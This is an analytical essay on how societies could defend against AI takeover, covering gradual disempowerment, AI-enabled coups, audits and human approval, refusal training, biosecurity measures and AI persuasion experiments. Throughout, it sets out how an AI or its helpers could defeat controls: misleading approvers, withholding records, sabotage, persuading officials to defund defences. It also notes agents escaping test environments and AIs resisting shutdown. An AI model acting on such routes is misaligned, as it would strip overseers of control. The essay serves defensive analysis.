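Most strategies rely on institutional resilience, the ability of governments, companies and courts to keep making and enforcing their own decisions under pressure. Chip limits work only if a licensing agency is willing to enforce them. An emergency shutdown requires an official willing to order it, and a warning sign inside a model helps only if an executive acts on it. An AI that captured a few offices could therefore disable several safeguards at once.

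An institution can lose that ability suddenly, when somebody seizes the institution, or gradually, as its staff hand their work to machines. The gradual loss is harder to recognise because it can happen without an attack or a power-seeking AI.

### Why institutions serve people at all

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people, since a government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than the steering, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a society whose institutions didn't need people.

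In the economy, companies and households depend on each other. Wages have been about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of it. Coffee companies supply coffee because drinkers have money, and most drinkers have money because they can do useful work. If AI did most of the work, less income would reach households, and companies would have less reason to make what households want.

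Governments depend on people in three main ways, and AI could weaken each of them:

- **Taxes.** A government that lives on its citizens' earnings has a reason to educate them and listen to them. If most revenue came from the profits of AI companies, that reason would shrink.
- **Force.** Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and rulers cannot afford to enrage the families they recruit from. Automated surveillance and weapons would need fewer such people.
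- **Law.** Officials and judges use discretion when they apply rules. AI systems that drafted and interpreted the law could make it so complex that citizens needed an AI to follow it.

The closest existing example is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income rather than taxes. Kulveit and colleagues note that such governments can act more independently of their citizens and buy the loyalty of the army and the rich.

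Competition pushes firms and armies to hand work and decisions to AI, because those that insist on human review will be slower than rivals that don't. Employers must also meet minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes for human workers, but face few equivalent costs for AI systems. People may stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, so human skills can decline before the machines are ready.

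David Krueger, who co-wrote the paper, thinks the process has begun. He told the Los Angeles Times that people increasingly delegate decisions to AI, including whom to kill in a war (*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026).

### How one loss leads to another

Institutions can correct one another, as when a government regulates a harmful industry, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can also work against the public. They give the example of tobacco companies, which used their money for decades to shape policy and public opinion.

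Policies meant to make up for people's lost economic power can weaken them politically. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government supports everyone with taxes on AI companies. People would have enough to live on, but they would depend on the government while it no longer depended on taxes from their earnings.

In the milder outcome, people stay rich and keep voting, but politicians follow AI advice that nobody can check, and most economic activity has little to do with what people want. In the worse outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people cannot afford necessities.

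None of this requires a misaligned AI. If a thousand companies each told an obedient system to cut costs, the result could be an economy that none of their owners would have chosen. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each system with its designers' intentions is not enough, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### How likely is the gradual loss?

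*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose influence. That assumption is open to doubt because building AI takes investors, paying customers and reliable courts. If household incomes collapsed, companies would sell less and might buy fewer chips, and angry voters could change the government before it stopped needing them. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy in which AI systems buy mostly from one another, but it would first have to survive the slump in household spending.

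A government's need for its people may also matter less to how it treats them than these arguments suggest. Pensioners pay little tax on wages and do no military service, yet many democracies treat them well, partly because they vote. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it remained one. These cases suggest that strong institutions can outlast the dependence that helped to create them. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves, and no country has yet tried to sustain a democracy in which most adults had little economic value.

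AI's physical dependence on people gives some protection in this scenario, but only to a minority. As long as AI needs miners, electricians and chip engineers, those workers can bargain, and governments have a reason to keep them content. If Cotra's guess is right and AI needs tens of millions of people, a government could pay those workers well and neglect almost everyone else. Clerks and officials, whose discretion restrains governments, may lose their leverage first because office work is easier to automate than repairing a power line.

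### Seizing power quickly

An AI-enabled coup is a sudden seizure of power by a small group that uses AI to do the work of soldiers, police officers and officials. With capable AI, a head of government could replace officials he distrusts with systems that obey only him. A developer could sell ministries software secretly built to serve the developer. A group with sole access to the best models could plan better than everyone else.

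Gradual disempowerment could take decades and stay within the law, but it makes a coup easier, which would be illegal and could take days. Each job that an institution automates removes a person who might have refused to take part in a coup.

A coup by people using AI could lead to an AI takeover. The plotters would have to trust their AI with a great deal of power, and they would have pushed aside the people who could have kept it in check. If the AI's aims differed from theirs, it could turn on them or wait until they could not run the country without it. Defences against human coups therefore also protect against AI takeover.

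### Making decisions harder to capture

The simplest defence is to require several people to approve important decisions. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of fooling any one official. If three officials must agree and they judge independently, it fools all three only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three rely on the same AI-written briefing, the chance returns to 20%. If they rely on it in half of all cases, the chance is about 10%. Requiring more approvals therefore does little unless the officials have separate sources of information.

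Human approval also takes time, and people cannot read everything that thousands of AI agents do. Rules can require people to make certain decisions, such as moving troops, dismissing judges or changing who may override an AI system. This matters most for decisions that are hard to undo. A mistaken parking fine can be reversed on appeal, but dismissing judges can remove the people who would hear an appeal.

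Kulveit and colleagues support mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on AI owning assets or trading in markets, but they expect such limits to serve "mostly as stopgaps". The more money a limit costs, the stronger the reason to evade it, and a company can technically comply with an oversight rule by having someone approve every decision without reviewing it. A country that adopts limits on its own may also fall behind countries that do not, and the most economic power would then be in the countries where people have the least influence.

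Outside auditors can check whether those approvals are genuine. Wasil and colleagues propose placing government auditors inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, with access to security-relevant information. They also propose that the government decide in advance which findings trigger an emergency plan and which agency must act. An executive who had come to trust the AI would then find it harder to dismiss a finding.

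Auditors are more likely to catch an AI that misbehaves often. If they check a random 1% of its decisions and always recognise a bad one, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one when there are 100 bad decisions, but only about 10% when there are ten. They would almost certainly miss a single decisive act. Random checks therefore work well for detecting routine abuse, but auditors should examine every decision about weapons, money transfers above a high limit or the AI's own permissions.

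Auditors also have to understand what they see. In one scenario from Wasil and colleagues, a company's AI suggests ways to make its own confinement more secure, and the scientists don't always understand why its suggestions should work. An auditor might need another AI to judge the suggestions, and would then have to trust that AI.

Audits of a single company will not detect gradual disempowerment, because each handover of work or decisions to AI may look sensible on its own. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track it across society. They suggest measuring AI's share of economic output, counted separately from the shares of labour and capital, the proportion of major company decisions that AI mostly makes, and the complexity of new laws. Nobody yet knows which values of these measures would mark a point of no return.

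### AI that refuses, and AI that competes

Developers could train AI to refuse unlawful orders, which could restore some of the discretion that automation removes. Like a conscientious officer, such a system would refuse to help arrest opposition politicians or falsify election results, and so would every copy of it. The defence fails if the person giving the orders can replace the system with a more obedient one. It also does little against a leader who first changes the law, or who splits an illegal plan into steps that each look lawful.

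An AI trained to judge which orders are legitimate, and to refuse the rest, might wrongly refuse a lawful order to shut down. Developers can reduce this risk by training the AI to decline to act but never to resist being stopped. However, an AI trained this way could not prevent a coup that its owners carried out without it.

Using several AI suppliers protects an institution from depending on one of them, but only if it has a second system ready, with its own access to the equipment. Smith relies on competition between suppliers in his Noahpinion post. Agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments in 2026, so suppliers that train their systems in similar ways may share weaknesses and could fail together.

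Competition also works against people, because it pushes companies to hand decisions to AI quickly. A ministry with three AI suppliers may be well protected against a coup by any one of them and still have no officials left who can do the work themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues also propose strengthening people's influence directly, through faster and more representative democratic procedures and AI delegates that argue for individual citizens. They say more direct democracy might not help, because it would leave the state more exposed to harmful shifts in public opinion. An AI able to shift opinion could then change the law more directly. As with any adviser, a citizen who cannot follow the debate cannot tell whether her AI delegate is representing her.

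| Defence | Against gradual loss of control | Against a sudden seizure | How an AI's helpers could weaken it | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by several people | Little, if they all rely on AI advice | Strong, if they judge independently | Give every approver the same misleading briefing | Partly dependent |
| Limits on decisions handed to AI | Slows it while rivals accept similar limits | Strong where they cover police and armed forces | Approve the AI's choices without reading them | Partly dependent |
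| Outside audits | Moderate, if they track the whole economy | Moderate, because preparations may come to light | Withhold records or discredit the auditors | Partly dependent |
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Almost none, since each step can be lawful | Strong, until somebody replaces the system | Retrain it or switch to another model | Partly dependent |
| Several AI suppliers | Little, because competition speeds up the handover | Moderate, if a second system is ready | Sign exclusive contracts or lock rivals out | Partly dependent |
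| Practised ability to work without AI | Moderate, because people keep skills and leverage | Strong against threats to stop a service | Sabotage single sites | Independent |

The ability to work without AI is the only independent measure in the table. A helper might wreck the controls at one power station, but could not remove the skills of crews in all the others. Even with capable robots, the AI could not remove those skills without killing or imprisoning the crews. The earlier proposal to keep people in maintenance jobs was only partly dependent because it also counted on those workers to supervise the AI.

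### When people cannot manage without AI

AI needs people to run its machines, but people increasingly need AI too. Smith gives the example of a hostile AI that stops a country's farm machinery. He compares the danger to the supply shortages of 2020, when the pandemic exposed how little slack companies had left in their supply chains.

How serious an AI's threat to stop the machines is depends on how quickly people could restart them. If a country's stored food lasts *S* days and its people need *R* days to get farm machinery running without the AI, the threat is serious only if *R* is greater than *S*. A government can therefore weaken the threat by storing more food or shortening the recovery, whether or not the AI depends on well-fed workers. The same comparison applies to a hospital's stock of medicines or a water company's full reservoir.

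Shortening the recovery takes skilled people, and some evidence suggests that AI makes skills harder to acquire. In a randomised controlled trial by Anthropic, which Smith cites, developers who had AI help scored lower on a quiz than those who did not. Anthropic compares the 17% gap to nearly two letter grades.

Because the trial assigned people at random, the AI help probably caused the gap. But the trial measured how well people learned something new over a short period, not whether experienced programmers forget what they already know or whether the AI group would have caught up with practice. It supports the narrower worry that new staff who learn a job with AI may never fully understand it, which is a problem for any plan that relies on them to take over in an emergency.

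A series of failures in the United States in November 2026 showed what such an emergency might look like. Microsoft's email service went down on 12 November. The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs US air traffic control, stopped departures nationwide for the longest time since the September 2001 attacks. United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase had trouble on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency's classified internal network followed a day later.

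On Fox News, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin linked the failures to AI. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) reports that he was passing on the opinion of an unnamed contact in the technology industry, who thought AI was rewriting code faster than older systems could handle. Mullin also called the incidents unrelated and said he was 98% certain they were not a cyberattack.

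The organisations affected gave more ordinary explanations. Walker (2026) reports in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* that JPMorgan Chase blamed an internal software bug, and the FAA blamed a flood of traffic that had destabilised old equipment. Microsoft cited a months-old bug, heavy traffic and reduced server capacity. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that these were cascading failures of a decades-old kind and had nothing to do with AI writing code.

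AI may still have contributed indirectly. Senator Mark Warner said that it finds security flaws so quickly that companies and agencies have to repair many systems at once, and those repairs can cause failures. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also attributed the outages to organisations updating old systems, though he did not blame AI. This explanation is more plausible than Mullin's, but nobody has shown that it accounts for any particular outage. The week may not have been very unusual either. Downdetector, which collects outage reports, received nearly 6 million from the United States in seven days, the most in a year, but it counted only three major outages over 30 days, compared with a typical five.

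Officials and experts disagreed about the cause while the failures were still happening. Herbert Lin of Stanford University thought it very unlikely that a single agent was behind them but told the Los Angeles Times that nobody could rule it out. An AI trying to cause confusion could hide behind a similar run of ordinary faults. Engineers who can keep a service running by hand can act before they know the cause.

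Organisations can find out whether they have such engineers only by trying to work without AI. An electricity company could switch off its AI tools for a day and have its staff balance supply and demand themselves, or a tax office could process a week of returns without AI. Regulators could require each essential service to report how long it took to recover and what it could not do. The exercises would cost money and cause mistakes, and organisations would be tempted to rehearse only the easy parts. An inspector could prevent that by choosing the day and the system without warning.

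## Do biosecurity defences work whoever is behind an attack?

A country whose engineers can run its services by hand has less to fear from an AI that threatens to stop its machines. Pandemic threats require different defences, known as biosecurity, which are meant to prevent dangerous outbreaks or limit their harm. A pandemic would kill workers the AI needs, but that would not deter a person using AI as a weapon, and an AI might win concessions just by threatening a pandemic.

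Early defences are meant to stop an attacker from obtaining a dangerous pathogen. They include safeguards on AI models, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and rules about who may do what in a laboratory. Later defences limit an outbreak by detecting it, cleaning the air, or protecting and vaccinating people.

Early defences have to recognise the attacker or what the attacker is trying to get, and an attacker who uses helpers with clean records can be harder to recognise. An air filter, which is a later defence, removes a virus whoever released it. But some later defences need honest people to run them, so not all of them count as independent.

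| Defence | How an AI's helpers could weaken it | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on AI models | Do the laboratory work for an AI that has no wish to refuse | Dependent |
| Screening of DNA orders | Make the buyer look trustworthy, though the check on the DNA itself remains | Partly dependent |
| Laboratory access rules | Misuse access they already have | Partly dependent |
| Early-warning sequencing | Persuade officials to ignore the alarm | Partly dependent |
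| Clean air | Sabotage single buildings | Independent |
| Protective equipment | Damage single stores | Independent |
| Fast vaccines | Interfere with the design or with a few factories | Partly dependent |

### How much AI helps a beginner

Safeguards on AI models matter most if the models help people do dangerous laboratory work. The models look very capable in testing. Smith's Noahpinion post quotes a report on a test of practical problem-solving in virus laboratories. Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6%.

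Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such models help people do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to have access to the leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to have access only to the internet. The models included o3 and Gemini 2.5, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Participants worked alone in four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

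Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference far too small to mean anything. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, and succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a slight hindrance) to 2.6 times.

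The trial is better at ruling out a huge effect than at detecting a moderate one. Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

A real attacker would face more obstacles than the trial's participants did, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to join the steps into one project. But an attacker might also get more help from AI, because the participants had only four hours of training in using it and the models date from mid-2025. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with the much stronger models of 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

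Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn some laboratory skills better by watching than by reading. They also think beginners may not notice when a model's advice is wrong, whereas a trained scientist could correct it and ask better questions.

That last point makes the trial less reassuring about takeover, because an AI with money would have no reason to recruit beginners when it could hire or deceive trained biologists. A model's refusals also would not stop an attack that the model itself was planning. Safeguards on models therefore defend against people who misuse AI, while the threat from a misaligned AI has to be addressed through alignment.

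Automation could also reduce the number of skilled people an attack requires. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of making a standard protein from $698 to $422 per gram. People still had to keep the laboratory running. The task was harmless and the equipment specialised, so the experiment is evidence that AI can improve a well-defined process, but weak evidence about harder tasks.

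### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. These companies can check who the customer is and whether the order matches a known dangerous sequence. Checking the customer is less effective if an AI recruits a respectable scientist to place the order, but checking the DNA gives the same result whoever is buying.

Screening also needs maintenance. In October 2025 researchers reported a gap in the screening software that suppliers use, and its makers had shipped fixes before the paper appeared. The Hindustan Times article sensibly concludes that a system that passes a test today may be unsafe a year later, so somebody has to pay for updates and check that suppliers install them.

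*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that American suppliers at first screened orders voluntarily, using software that private organisations developed in the mid-2000s. In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal research money. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, an executive order in May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace those rules.

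The replacement came on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the desktop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

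Screening becomes harder for an AI's helpers to defeat when the verified screeners must report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers must report any concern they cannot resolve. An AI that had won over a manager at one supplier could not then be sure of keeping a suspicious order quiet.

The policy's main weakness is that it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. The Nuclear Threat Initiative also points out that a future administration could revise the policy and that NIST's work depends on funding. Wang (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that the money will arrive in time.

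Congress could require every DNA provider to screen orders. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would have the commerce secretary issue binding rules. The House has its own bill, and NTI wants Congress to merge the two and pass the result early in the term that begins in January 2027. Support for a mandate is unusually broad. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes a supportive open letter from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and from American companies that make DNA.

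The European Union is at an earlier stage. At the end of 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act, consisting of a regulation and a directive (OTS, *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats*, 2026). The proposal includes DNA screening, according to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group. In November politicians and industry representatives were still discussing the act's final form at the European Parliament (Metro.cz, *Biotech Act*).

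*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists Britain, which issued voluntary screening guidance in 2024, among the places with initiatives parallel to the American one. Hopkins suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to sell in the American market.

Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous orders in realistic tests. But Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), writing for Sentinel in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, admit that AI agents may already have made many current screening methods inadequate without further fixes. They expect those fixes to work, but say that screening could become less robust than they had hoped and that they would then give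 it a lower priority. Screening is Sentinel's central cause, so this admission is a good reason not to rely on screening alone.

### Inside the laboratory

Laboratory rules determine who may handle dangerous material and which experiments are too risky. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, director of the US National Institutes of Health, on a policy issued in July. The policy treats some kinds of research as too dangerous to pursue and holds researchers, institutions and funders accountable for reporting risks.

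Enforcement is patchy even where no AI is involved. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* describes unlicensed American laboratories that were discovered only by accident, and border agents who can seize suspect material but have no standard procedure for identifying it. The Defense Department spent years shipping live dangerous bacteria to other laboratories. Enforcement that misses accidents and amateurs will probably miss a careful insider too.

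Access rules depend on someone at the bench being able to notice something wrong. In an automated laboratory that takes orders over the internet, few people may see the work, and each may see only a small part of it. Monrad and colleagues are starting a programme on automated laboratories and on companies that do experiments for clients. They also want better ways to pass signs of misuse to the police. If companies share what they see, they may detect misuse that none of them could detect alone.

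### After an outbreak begins

Investigators may need years to establish how an epidemic started. In 1979 an outbreak killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Investigators later found that the victims had been in a line downwind of a military plant, according to the Hindustan Times article. Defences against an outbreak already under way can begin before anyone knows whether it is natural, accidental or deliberate, or whether an AI had a part in it.

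The first defence is early warning. Most routine tests look for known viruses. Sequencing reads the genetic material in a sample of air or waste water, so it could detect a virus nobody has seen before. If infections triple every five days, a warning 15 days earlier comes when the outbreak is one twenty-seventh of the size. But officials have to believe the warning and act on it, so an attacker's helpers in a health ministry could weaken this defence.

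Ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light reduce the amount of any airborne pathogen that people breathe in. They work without anyone having to diagnose the disease or decide how to respond during an attack. Covering a whole country is slow because workers have to install the equipment building by building, but an attacker would also have to disable it building by building.

Protective equipment can be ready much sooner. A country with ten million essential workers, each using two disposable masks a day for six months, would need about 3.6 billion masks, or ten million reusable respirators with spare filters. Either would let those workers keep power, water and food supplies going while everyone else stayed at home.

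However, if governments stockpiled only for the workers AI depends on, a pandemic would do the AI less harm. This is speculative, and the stockpile would still save a great many lives, but it is a reason to protect everyone else as well.

Vaccines take longest. Regulators authorised the first Covid vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and that was exceptionally fast. AI may shorten the design stage, but companies still have to test, manufacture and deliver the vaccine. The other defences give them time to do this.

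Researchers lack good measurements of what all these defences would achieve together, so the case for them rests partly on estimates. The best-known estimate is from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

### How many contacts need protection?

Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, answers a scenario in which a misaligned AI kills most of humanity with biological weapons in 2030. He thinks that cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease 4-fold. Tests that told people at once that they were infected, so that they could isolate, might cut it 3-fold, and a stronger immune response in the nose and lungs 1.5-fold. Multiplied together, these give

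4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

An outbreak shrinks when its reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, is below 1. Measles, which spreads about as fast as any known disease, has a reproduction number of roughly 15 where nobody is immune. Dividing that by 18 gives about 0.83, so Buterin concludes that even measles would stop spreading.

That result requires the full protection to apply everywhere. Suppose instead that it applies to a share *c* of contacts and that the rest have none. The reproduction number then falls from *R*₀ to

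*R* = *R*₀ × (1 − *c* + *c*/18)

| Share of contacts protected | Starting from 3 (roughly early Covid) | Starting from 15 (roughly measles) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 15.0 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 7.9 |
| 71% | just under 1 | 4.9 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 0.2 | just under 1 |

This model is only illustrative. It assumes that the disease spreads through the air, that nobody is immune at the start and that people do not otherwise change their behaviour. It also assumes that the effects of the three measures multiply and that unprotected contacts are scattered at random, when in reality they would cluster, for example in crowded homes or poor countries. If members of an unprotected group mostly met one another, the disease would keep spreading among them at nearly its original rate, whatever the average level of protection.

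The share of contacts a defence covers matters more than how well it protects each one. Even perfect protection would have to cover 67% of contacts to stop a disease if each case initially infects 3 people, and 93% if each infects 15. Upgrading filters in buildings that already have them therefore helps less than installing ordinary filters in buildings that have none.

The 18-fold figure also leaves little margin for the most contagious diseases. Buterin's range is 10- to 20-fold, and after a 10-fold cut each measles case would still infect 1.5 other people on average, even with every contact protected. His figure for testing depends on infected people staying at home. If only half of those who learned they were infected did so, testing would cut transmission 1.5-fold instead of 3-fold, and the total cut would drop to 9-fold. That would stop a disease like early Covid from spreading, but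 not one like measles.

Partial coverage still helps a great deal. If 100 people are infected and each infects three others on average, the fifth round of new infections contains 24,300 people. With half of all contacts protected, it contains about 760, which gives hospitals and vaccine makers far more time.

An attack can still do harm if defences push the reproduction number below 1. At 0.83, each person infected at the outset leads to about six cases in total, including their own. An attacker who infected 10,000 people directly would cause about 60,000 cases, which would be a disaster but a limited one. Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already held a strong position, because it would have much to lose.

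### Would anyone build them in time?

Buterin says his defences work only if the AI does not control all the local authorities that run physical security, cannot hack every country's defences at once, and does not dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to prepare. These conditions concern institutions and people, so the pandemic route is connected to the other two routes.

Most of the objections in replies to his essay are about timing. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that careful preparation could defeat any particular biological attack, but he expects power to be so concentrated by then that nobody would be able to prepare. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, adds that AI systems would produce the defences, so if the best systems were working together against people, they could fail to produce a crucial defence or produce a poor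 one.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could change the balance of power, thinks people could catch this. A company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defences and ask human experts for a separate list. If the AI missed an excellent idea, that would be suspicious. Kokotajlo replies that people wouldn't agree on what the omission meant, because companies neglect good ideas all the time for innocent reasons. He seems right, at least while the company's leaders trust the AI.

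Demski's objection applies strongly to a new vaccine that only an AI can design, but much less to a ventilation system. Engineers already know how to build filters and respirators, and a technician with a meter can check whether a filter works without understanding AI. Putting these defences in place before anyone relies on superhuman systems avoids most of the sabotage problem, but governments could still choose not to pay for them. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky doubts that they will, noting that even Covid-19 did not lead to massive investment in defences against the next pandemic.

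Governments have a reason to fund biosecurity defences whatever they believe about AI. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University wants more money for vaccines, hospitals and other pandemic preparations whether the next outbreak is natural or man-made, according to Wang.

### What an AI could still do

If all of this worked, an AI could no longer use a human pandemic to take control or to frighten a government into concessions. It could still work through people and institutions, because defences such as air filters don't stop a company's executives from trusting the wrong AI system.

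It could still threaten to stop farm machinery or a power grid. Biological attacks on crops or livestock would also remain possible, and clean indoor air would not protect crops in a field. According to the Hindustan Times article, such an attack could disrupt food supplies and halt exports long before investigators found the cause. Buterin says his argument leaves out some more exotic biological dangers and tiny armed drones.

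The defences also need upkeep. Filters clog, respirators age, and sequencing laboratories lose funding when years pass without an outbreak. If an AI that wanted to get rid of the defences could persuade enough voters and finance ministers that the money was being wasted, it would not need to break into anything.

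## Can people be protected against manipulation by AI?

Until AI has capable robots, it needs people for nearly everything it does in the physical world, such as carrying a hard drive, signing for a delivery or doing manual work by following instructions through an earpiece. An AI that couldn't win anyone over would be limited to what it can do online. Protecting people against manipulation, meaning influence by deception, pressure or the exploitation of weaknesses, therefore matters most before robots can do this work.

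Defences against manipulation are meant to limit how many people an AI can get to help it. If they work, they also strengthen every other safety measure that a few human helpers could defeat.

An AI could get people to help it in four ways. Persuasion changes what people believe or want, so they help willingly. Deception about identity works on people whose views haven't changed, such as a clerk who believes she is following her manager's instructions. Payment can work on people who have no view at all, such as a courier who carries a parcel for an ordinary fee. Threats can work even on people who know who is asking and would rather refuse.

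A defence against one kind of manipulation may do nothing against the others. Someone who has learned to weigh arguments may still pay a false invoice, and a bank that blocks suspicious payments cannot stop someone from choosing to help an AI. Most of the experiments are about persuasion, partly because it would be unethical for researchers to blackmail participants.

### AI against professional persuaders

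The strongest evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. The research team was led from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a human or an AI, without knowing which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

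The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. Nineteen professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, moved opinion 5.9 points less than AI did.

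Forty-three of the debaters came back and spent eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI and see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

The last experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £820,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more, over three times the canvassers' effect.

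AI seems to win mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making false ones.

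As a simple defence, an organisation could therefore insist that important requests fit on one page, and messaging services could limit how fast an account writes. But the limit in the experiment only brought AI down to the level of a coached elite debater, and an AI with enough chips could hold thousands of such conversations at once.

### From a changed opinion to a harmful act

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate the same proposals again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who did so, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

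How reassuring this is depends on what an AI needs from someone. A loyal helper has to stay convinced for years, but someone whose signature the AI needs only has to stay convinced until they sign, even if they later regret it. An AI could also keep talking to the person, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or make it grow.

The experiments are weaker evidence about harmful requests. Participants could lose at most £1, which went to a well-known charity, and nobody asked them to betray an employer or break a law. They were also paid volunteers who had agreed to chat with a stranger, whereas a real target can end the chat.

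In a smaller trial, *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), an agent built on ChatGPT-4o, an older model, did ask some participants for money without giving a specific purpose. The odds that people paid were about 85% lower than when the agent asked for a donation to Save the Children. People evidently resist a request with no stated purpose much better than an appeal to something they already approve of.

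People may be less careful with advice they have asked for. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a national trial of 6,474 people in which up to 79% followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after a 20-minute conversation. More than 60% followed even high-stakes recommendations. Those people presumably thought the advice was good for them. Persuading someone to do harm is a different task, and the experiments measure it far less well.

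### Labels, warnings and training

The most obvious protection is to tell people when an AI wrote something. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested this on 1,601 Americans, who each read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how much opinions changed.

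Labels also rely on the sender's honesty. An AI running on hidden chips would not label its messages, and a human helper could send them under his own name.

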